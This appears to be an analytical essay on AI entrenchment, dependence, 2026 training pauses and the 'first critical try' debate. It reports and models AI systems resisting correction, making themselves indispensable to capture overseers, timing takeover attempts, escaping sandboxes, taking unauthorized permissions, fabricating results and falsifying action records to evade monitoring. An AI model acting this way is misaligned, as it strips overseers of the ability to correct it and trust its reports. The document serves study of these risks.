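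Entrenchment also raises the standard of proof for withdrawal. The expected harm of 10 might be a 10% chance of a failure that would cost 100. If withdrawal costs 2, the council should act when it thinks the failure is more than 2% likely, but if withdrawal costs 50, it should act only when it thinks the failure is more than 50% likely.

Competition can reduce the benefit of withdrawing a harmful product. Suppose a product does 10 units of harm, but if its developer withdrew it, rivals would replace 90% of its use with something equally harmful. Withdrawal would then prevent only 1 unit of harm, so it wouldn't be worthwhile even if it caused a loss of only 2 units.

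The council may be right to keep the system after five years, since removing it would do more damage than leaving it in place. Its mistake, if it made one, came earlier. Suppose it could have held the cost of withdrawal at 4 by spending 0.5 a year to keep a few assessors in practice. Over five years it would have spent 2.5 to save 6 if the fault came to light. That is worthwhile only if such a fault is more than about 42% likely, so a council might reasonably decline. But if many councils declined, a shared fault could leave the whole country unable to replace the system.

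### Deliberate resistance and entrenchment compared

The two obstacles can look alike from outside, since in both cases people want to change a system and don't manage it. They differ in several ways:

| | Deliberate resistance | Entrenchment |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | The system has a reason to hide it until someone tries to correct it | Nobody has to hide it, but it builds up slowly and nobody may be adding up the total |
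| Reversibility | Ends if people change the system's goal or overpower it, but may become permanent if the system wins | Usually reversible at a price, though the price tends to rise |
| Remedy | Change the system's incentives or contain it | Keep trained staff and backups, practise shutdowns, and agree on limits with competitors |

Entrenchment is usually less of an obstacle to repair than to removal. If the vendor can fix the council's system for 3, the council will pay, because the fault costs it 10. A system that was protecting its goal might resist repair as well as removal.

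Remedies for active resistance may do little for entrenchment, and vice versa. People can depend on a perfectly corrigible system too heavily to switch it off, and a team of trained assessors is less useful if the system can sabotage their records. A practice shutdown could help with both problems, because it would show how hard it would be to manage without the system and might expose any attempt to interfere. It tests entrenchment better, though, since a system that recognized the exercise could cooperate and resist only a real shutdown.

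### Evidence on dependence

The best large-scale evidence on dependence concerns individual users. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They used AI models to rate each conversation for its potential to distort a person's beliefs, replace their value judgments, or lead them to act against their values. They also looked for conditions that might make these effects more likely, including dependence. Signs of dependence ranged from habitual checking to users saying they couldn't get through the day without the AI system.

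Severe cases were rare. Anthropic's summary gives these rates:

| What the conversation showed | Severe cases |
|---|---|
| Potential to distort beliefs | 1 in 1,300 |
| Potential to distort value judgments | 1 in 2,100 |
| Potential to distort actions | 1 in 6,000 |
| Reliance or dependency | 1 in 2,500 |

Milder signs of dependence appeared in about 1 conversation in 150. At these rates, a service with 100 million conversations a day, the scale Sharma and colleagues use as an illustration, would have about 40,000 a day showing severe dependence. About a quarter of users with moderate or severe dependence seemed to have no working support from other people.

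In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, the proportion with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't tell why. The models, the users who leave ratings, or people's willingness to discuss personal problems may have changed.

Users gave these conversations more favourable ratings than average. Ratings fell below average when there were signs that a user had acted against their own values, but users who had adopted false beliefs stayed satisfied. This is weak evidence that people will defend a system that makes them dependent, because someone who likes a conversation may not object if the company changes the model.

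The study has other limits as evidence about entrenchment. It counts conversations rather than people, covers one company's consumer product, and can't show whether a hospital or a ministry could manage without AI. Sharma and colleagues also don't treat lost skill as disempowerment in itself, so by their definition a sailor who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has GPS is no less empowered. That seems to describe the sailor's present situation reasonably well, but the lost skill still makes switching GPS off more disruptive.

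### Entrenchment on purpose

A single AI system might also pursue entrenchment deliberately. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, analyses an agent whose overseers can change or stop it at any time. The agent is "settled", meaning that it sees no value in their corrections, because it doesn't expect overseers to teach it anything about its goal or to catch errors in its work. It therefore treats any interference with its goal as pure loss. If overseers intervene with probability *v*, and an intervention causes the agent a loss of *L*, its expected loss from this standing risk is *vL*.

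The agent can accept this risk, make itself indispensable, influence its overseers or remove them. Clark prices each alternative to acceptance. It is worthwhile for the agent if

*q* × Δ − *c* − *p* × (*L*′ − *vL*) > 0

Here *q* is the probability that the attempt works, Δ is the part of the standing risk that a successful attempt removes, and *c* is what the agent gives up to make the attempt. The attempt also has a probability *p* of provoking an intervention that would not otherwise have happened, in which case the agent loses *L*′.

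An agent's incentive to make itself indispensable is weakest when people rarely want to stop it. Suppose overseers have a 20% chance of intervening and the agent loses 50 if they do, so its expected loss is 10. If it tries to make itself indispensable, it has a 60% chance of lowering the probability of intervention to 5%, which would reduce the expected loss by 7.5. The agent loses 1 by trying, and the attempt has a 5% chance of provoking an intervention in which it loses 60. Its expected net gain is 0.6 × 7.5 − 1 − 0.05 × (60 − 10) = 1, so it goes ahead. If overseers had only a 2% chance of intervening, the expected loss would be 1, and even a 60% chance of eliminating it wouldn't justify the attempt.

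Clark argues that an agent with a good goal may behave in the same way. An agent that wants people to flourish gains nothing by killing them, but it could still see its overseers' interventions as obstacles to human welfare and quietly make the overseers less able to intervene. Usually only a few people oversee a system that affects many. If 8,000 overseers act for 8 billion people, and the agent adds up everyone's welfare, the overseers' loss of autonomy affects only one person in a million.

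Clark identifies several exceptions. An agent won't capture its overseers if it treats respecting people's autonomy as a rule it must not break. It also has much more reason to hold back if its idea of welfare includes living under accountable power, because capturing the overseers would then harm everybody. And an agent that values correction, like the uncertain robot in the off-switch game, has a reason to protect the overseers' power. It is unclear how many real AI systems have settled goals. Clark's argument shows that an incentive exists under certain conditions, but not how often AI systems would act on it.

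In the outcome Clark describes, people keep formal authority but can't use it. Kulveit and colleagues describe much the same outcome arising from competition among many systems. So if a ministry can't switch off its AI, this doesn't prove that distributed optimization was the cause, because a single agent may have planned it.

Clark's distinction between trust and capture suggests how investigators could tell whether the dependence arose through drift or a plan. Overseers who trust a system have an accurate view of it and could still intervene, but choose not to. Capture means the system has reduced their information, their options or their ability to coordinate. If the ministry lost its trained staff because finance officials cut the budget, it probably drifted into dependence. If the AI system had understated the quality of the backup for years, a plan would be more likely. In that case,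 new staff alone wouldn't solve the problem, because the system could mislead them too.

### The pauses of 2026

Several pauses in 2026 show that developers can still stop training. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. thenote.app's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* quotes OpenAI as saying its largest planned training run would remain on hold while it gathered more evidence of safety. Anthropic announced in late August that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

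In September an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and the company stopped training its most capable models. The pause lasted 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that during the pause OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws this exposed. Training resumed on 1 October without internet access.

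OpenAI also cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relays reports that in internal tests the model disobeyed instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks.

These decisions count against the view that competition already makes it impossible to stop, since OpenAI gave up a major release during a close contest with Anthropic. But they resemble the council's decision in the first year, when withdrawal was easy. GPT-6.1 Astra had no customers yet, so no business depended on it, and OpenAI did not take away a model that customers were already using in any of these cases.

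The stops were also fairly short. On 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, less than two months after cancelling its predecessor. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company said the new model beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of professional work, at a fraction of the cost.

A developer also has to know when to stop. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research reported several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI said it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but that the two groups hadn't verified the fixes.

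A developer that pauses alone loses ground to its rivals, which helps explain why both companies have called for the industry to pace itself. If a developer is 30 days ahead of its rival and pauses alone for 11 days, it loses more than a third of its lead, but it loses none if both pause for the same time. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposes placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally.

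Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. Neither pledge required a company to slow down on its own. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, Anthropic was days from its stock market debut, which would add public shareholders to those who could lose money if it paused again.

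## The first critical try when failures arrive gradually

People can learn from a failure and repair their AI systems only if they survive it. The last premise of the classic argument is that AI failures will at some point become too severe to survive. From then on, a method of aligning AI has to work the first time people depend on it.

The premise is easiest to picture with one machine released at one moment. When thousands of systems fail at different times, mostly in small ways, it is much less clear what counts as a "try" or which try is critical.

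### What the premise claims

*On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* distinguishes several ideas that the phrase combines. In a broad sense, a critical try is any action that would end in disaster if some assumption behind it were false. Drinking from a bottle of water is one, because the drinker assumes that the water isn't poisoned and could die before finding out that it is. People drink it anyway because the assumption is almost certainly true.

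By definition, humanity also can't learn from a catastrophe that destroys it, but this has no bearing on how likely the catastrophe is. Carlsmith imagines a small, novel experiment near a supervolcano. If the experiment somehow set off an eruption that killed everyone, there would be no second attempt, but that isn't very worrying if the evidence suggests that such an eruption is extremely unlikely.

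People can still learn from lesser failures, for example by catching an AI system trying to gain power. They also sometimes get difficult things right the first time, as they did with the moon landing, by practising in safer conditions that resemble the real ones closely enough. So the premise also requires that the conditions in which people can safely test AI differ too much from the dangerous ones for the lessons to carry over, and most of the dispute is about whether they do.

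According to Carlsmith, the dangerous conditions begin when AI systems could take over if they tried, because people's safety then depends on the systems' motives. People may not know when they have reached this point. Getting past it safely once doesn't end the risk, since someone may build a more capable system the next year. If each of ten successive generations of systems had an independent 5% chance of a failure that nobody survived, the chance of at least one such failure would be about 40%.

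### Before and after

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe the central difficulty as a gap between "before", when an AI system is too weak to kill everyone or to stop people from changing its goals, and "after", when it would succeed if it tried. Engineers can only test their methods before the gap, but the methods have to work after it.

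Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to testing whether a colleague would make a good dictator by first making him the mock dictator of a town. He may behave well only because the townspeople can still throw him out, so the test reveals little about what he would do with an army.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, doubt that there is such a sharp line. Cars and planes became safer because people built them, saw what went wrong and changed the next version. There is a large middle ground between a powerless agent and one that can easily take over the world. Nobody could easily shut down Microsoft, for example, but Microsoft couldn't easily conquer the world either. Barnett and his co-authors expect AI systems to pass through this middle ground too, which would give people time to notice and correct problems. They add that OpenAI made its language models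 far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 by releasing them and fixing what went wrong.

Yudkowsky and Soares had already considered slow progress, using an analogy with captive dragons. They argue that it matters little how quickly the dragons grow up, because the adults will roast their captors either way. Barnett and colleagues object that nobody can know this about animals that don't exist. That is fair, but the underlying argument doesn't depend on the analogy. Even if capabilities rise smoothly, they reach a level at which failures are unsurvivable, and what people learned below that level still has to hold above it.

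Someone walking out onto a frozen lake faces a similar change, from a risk of wet feet near the shore to a risk of drowning further out. The water gets deeper gradually, but the walker still has to apply lessons from the shallows to ice over deep water. Those lessons carry over well if the ice is equally thick, because the depth of the water doesn't affect how much weight the ice can bear. An AI system that wants power may be different, because it has a new reason to try to take power once it can succeed. Its behaviour could then get worse at the same point as the consequences do.

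Suppose such a system will attempt a takeover only when it is at least 80% likely to succeed. If its chances start at 10% and rise by one percentage point a week, people will see 70 weeks of good behaviour and then a sudden attempt that probably works, even though the system's power grew gradually.

Systems that differed in how much risk they would accept would find it harder to wait as a group, because the boldest might try when its chance of success was only 5%. People would then have a 95% chance of surviving and learning from the attempt. Copies of one model with the same threshold would give no such warning. Learning from early attempts is dangerous, though, so people would need to act on the first few.

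One OpenAI researcher who disagrees with the book argues that current AI systems aren't perfect at anything, so it would be odd if many copies from several companies all hid their aims perfectly for years. The researcher expects to see increasingly large failures well before one that could kill everyone, but accepts that humanity may get many chances and waste them all.

Other researchers reply that if a company trains its models against each kind of misbehaviour it finds, the models may mainly learn to hide it, and the drop in visible failures will look like progress. That drop is good news only if the failures people find are a fair sample of the ones they miss.

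### Replacing the gap with small steps

The book's critics and defenders disagree about how much its argument depends on a sudden jump in capability. Clara Collier, a critic, says in a comment on *Contra Collier on IABIED* (the book's initials) that the book's scenario makes sense only if the first AGI is radically different from earlier systems. The essay she was answering argues that catastrophe is the most likely outcome even if capabilities grow relatively slowly, and it points out that the AI in the book's scenario can't improve itself much until after humanity has lost power.

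*I enjoyed most of IABIED* suggests that researchers may have had very capable AI for some time before anyone builds a superintelligence, and so may be much more experienced by then than they are today. It criticizes the book for saying almost nothing about this possibility or why it wouldn't improve the outcome.

*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* goes further and describes how people might cross the gap in small steps. It accepts that a takeover is plausible but rejects Yudkowsky and Soares's confidence. In its main proposal, developers first train AI agents on research tasks that would take a human expert 12 months and that people can still check. They then ask these agents to build a system that reliably follows instructions on 24-month tasks, and that system builds the next.

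Several 12-month agents could work together to check a single 24-month agent. They could also test it on hard forecasting questions about past events, using answers that they have and it doesn't. Each generation has to align a successor only slightly more capable than itself, and the work put into oversight grows along with the systems that need it.

The essay adds that the early agents needn't be trustworthy enough to rule the world, because to take over they would have to disobey instructions on a research task much like the ones they trained on. Their training is better evidence about how they would behave on such a task than about what they would do in command of an army.

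Readers objected that the first step assumes much of what it needs to prove. One pointed out that Claude still cheated on one-hour programming tasks. Developers can check automatically for some kinds of cheating in code, but it is much harder to check whether a change to an AI system will make it more trustworthy. Another recalled an early experiment in which human graders rewarded a simulated hand for holding a ball. The hand learned to look as if it was holding the ball, which fooled the graders. AI systems might likewise learn to produce convincing but flawed safety arguments.

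The essay replies that people need to verify only the first system in the chain, and each system can then verify its successor. This avoids one enormous leap, but small errors could build up. If each handover had a 98% chance of producing a trustworthy successor, the chance that 20 in a row would succeed is about 67%. Better checking would help, unless all the checkers had the same blind spot.

The proposal also seems to move the critical try rather than remove it. If people can't check the later systems, much depends on when they hand over the checking. That could happen well before any AI system is able to seize power.

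### A backlog of failures

If one machine could end the world, the critical try is the decision to run it. With thousands of systems that companies constantly release and update, there may be no single release that determines the outcome. People could still lose control if too many systems failed within a short time, as in Carlsmith's cases of correlated failure. Keeping control then depends on how fast people correct failures relative to how fast new ones occur.

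A simple model with purely illustrative numbers shows how this could work. Suppose serious failures occur independently and at random, averaging two a month across all AI systems. Each stays open until people find and correct it. People can recover from up to four open failures at once but not from five, perhaps because each failure damages the institutions that would have to fix the others.

The average number of open failures, *m*, is the monthly rate multiplied by the average time to correct one. The number open at a given moment, *N*, then follows a Poisson distribution, which describes counts of independent random events. The chance of five or more is:

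P(*N* ≥ 5) = 1 − e⁻ᵐ × (1 + *m* + *m*²/2 + *m*³/6 + *m*⁴/24)

| Average time to correct a failure | Average number open | Chance that five or more are open at a given moment | Average wait until five are first open |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of a month | 0.5 | 0.02% | 30 years |
| Half a month | 1 | 0.4% | 3.7 years |
| One month | 2 | 5% | 10 months |
| Two months | 4 | 37% | Under 5 months |

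The waits start from a moment when no failures are open. Correction times are assumed to follow an exponential distribution, in which most failures take less time than average to correct and a few take much longer.

Taking four times as long to correct each failure, two months instead of half a month, makes it about 100 times as likely that five or more are open at once. Even in the half-month row, where that chance is 0.4% at any given moment, people would on average reach five open failures in less than four years, and they have to stay below five at all times.

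The failure that takes people past the limit may be no worse than the others. If it had come a week later, after people had closed one of the other four, they might have fixed it routinely. The critical event in this model is the backlog reaching a certain size, which can happen without anyone launching or deciding anything at that moment.

People might not notice it either. Suppose a failure takes a month and a half to notice and then half a month to fix. On average, people would know of one open failure when there were four. Their records would match the second row of the table, although they were actually in the last.

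The model's assumption that people can work on every failure at once is optimistic. If a single team handled them one at a time, at half a month each, it would barely keep up, and the average wait until five failures were open would drop from 3.7 years to about seven and a half months.

Real failures also often share a cause. Suppose failures still average two a month but arrive in groups of four, about every two months. If correction takes half a month, the chance that five or more are open at a given moment rises from 0.4% to about 4%. The average wait until that happens falls to about seven months, because a second group only has to arrive before people have corrected every failure in the first.

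If a shared cause makes five systems fail at once, people are past the limit immediately, however fast they work. The cause might be a flaw in a widely used model, or a war that gives many systems an opportunity at the same time. In either case, the premise about the first critical try applies much as it does to a single machine, because people have to prevent the cause from ever taking effect. But if people find a shared flaw in one copy before the others fail, they can correct every copy in the same way.

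The model leaves out learning. Each correction might prevent later failures, as Barnett and colleagues expect. But the number of systems is also growing. If it doubled every year, the failure rate per system would have to halve every year to keep the total at two failures a month.

### What developers learned in 2026

Events in 2026 give some idea of how well developers learn from failures they survive. In May, METR published its *Frontier Risk Report* on the risk that AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would act against people's intentions. The report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted this way, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Some agents broke out of test environments, some gave themselves unauthorized permissions, and some invented results or tried to hide what they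 had done.

The count shows that the problem wasn't limited to one unusual case, but it isn't a failure rate, because it excludes the tasks the agents completed without trouble and the incidents nobody found. Many of the incidents may also have been much smaller than the failures in the backlog model.

In July, two months after the report, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Breaking out of a test environment was already a known kind of failure, but this time hundreds of agents took part. Anthropic also reported cases in which agents had escaped restrictions to cheat on tasks. So developers had received plenty of smaller warnings, but these didn't prevent a larger failure of a similar kind.

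OpenAI was also slow to recognize the July failure. The Decoder reports that at least a week passed between the first problematic behaviour and OpenAI discovering that its own models were responsible. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. The agents' behaviour was conspicuous, so a less obvious failure could have gone unrecognized for much longer.

People also misunderstood the cause at first. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators, had assumed that the agents were looking for the test's answers, when they were looking for information about its scoring. A company that responded only by guarding the answers better would not have addressed the cause.

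Late in the investigation, Cotra and her colleagues found that agents had been working on ways to falsify records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts they studied contained a disguised action. Most of these actions seemed to be small, fairly obvious tests, and the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer rather than a person. But people rely on the same records to learn from a failure.

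She saw the incident as a major warning, and possibly the last one. Compared with the cheating that researchers knew about six months earlier, it felt to her like more than half the way to a full AI takeover. She expected that within another six months, agents would probably be able to set up a hidden operation inside an AI company and keep it running. Those agents could then recruit newer models and weaken the company's monitoring. She was not predicting a takeover within those six months.

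"More than half the way" is an impression, since nobody has a way to measure distance from a takeover. The agents were also trying to pass a test, and finding a way to cheat on one is very different from wanting to control a company. Cotra's worry about later warnings is more convincing. The July agents made little effort to hide from people but seemed quite capable of it, and agents that did hide might leave investigators much less to study.

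OpenAI paused some training after July and let outsiders investigate, but in September one of its models again got onto the internet when it wasn't supposed to. Cotra had feared that an earlier warning might be the last, but this was another one, and it came before any disaster. It also showed that the earlier changes hadn't fully prevented the same kind of failure.

Most of these changes limited what the agents could do, and few addressed why the agents did it. Cutting off internet access, as OpenAI did when it resumed training in October, is a sensible precaution that works whatever an agent's motives are. But the same motives could lead to a different failure where agents still have access to something valuable, and many useful agents need the internet for their work.

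METR has proposed deeper investigations, in which independent researchers would run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. They might also retrain a model without part of its data to see whether the behaviour disappeared. They would try to find out where the agents' motives came from and whether the developer's planned fix would address them.

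According to The Decoder, METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months. If serious failures came twice a month, several investigations would be running at once. Developers can stop an incident before they understand it, but until they understand it, they can't be confident that it won't happen again.

This record gives some support to both sides of the dispute over before and after. Failures became visible while people could still respond, as the OpenAI researcher predicted. But they also grew faster than developers learned to prevent them, and some of the agents had begun trying to hide the evidence. None of the incidents shows how an AI system would behave if it could take over.

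### Why slow harms may teach less

The July attack at least had a victim, a date and a set of agents to investigate. Slow harms may have none of these, so people may learn less from them, even with more time to notice them.

Suppose a city uses AI agents to handle tenants' repair requests, and the share of requests that the agents wrongly reject grows by 2% of its previous value each month. An alarm that goes off only when the share rises by 10% from one month to the next will never sound, even though the share will have doubled after three years.

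If somebody does notice, the cause will be hard to establish. During those three years, the buildings got older, the repair budget shrank and the city changed its rules. The agents' software also went through many updates, none of which made a visible difference. After a sudden failure, investigators can ask what changed that day, but here no single day stands out.

There may also be no agreed standard of comparison. Officials who joined last year think the present rejection rate is normal, and the staff who used to judge requests have left, so someone who says the service has got worse can't easily prove it.

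Responsibility is spread out too. One company supplied the model, another built the agents, the city chose the targets, and many tenants used their own AI systems to write the requests. Each contributed a little to the problem, so none has much reason to pay for an investigation or accept its conclusions. A thorough investigation also needs evidence that several companies may prefer to keep private.

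Leaded petrol shows how long learning can take under such conditions. Companies began selling it in the 1920s, and some doctors warned of the danger almost immediately. But people also took in lead from paint, water pipes and food cans, which made it hard to blame any one source. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson argued that scientists had mistaken typical levels of lead in the body for natural ones, because everyone they tested was already contaminated. The United States began reducing lead in petrol in the 1970s, and the last country to sell it for cars stopped in 2021.

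The city could detect its own slow harm more easily by sending one request in 20, chosen at random, to human staff. If the agents rejected a far larger share of requests than the staff did, age, budgets and rules couldn't explain the difference, since both groups would face the same conditions. This check would cost money every year and would be much easier to arrange while the city still employed people who knew how to judge a request.
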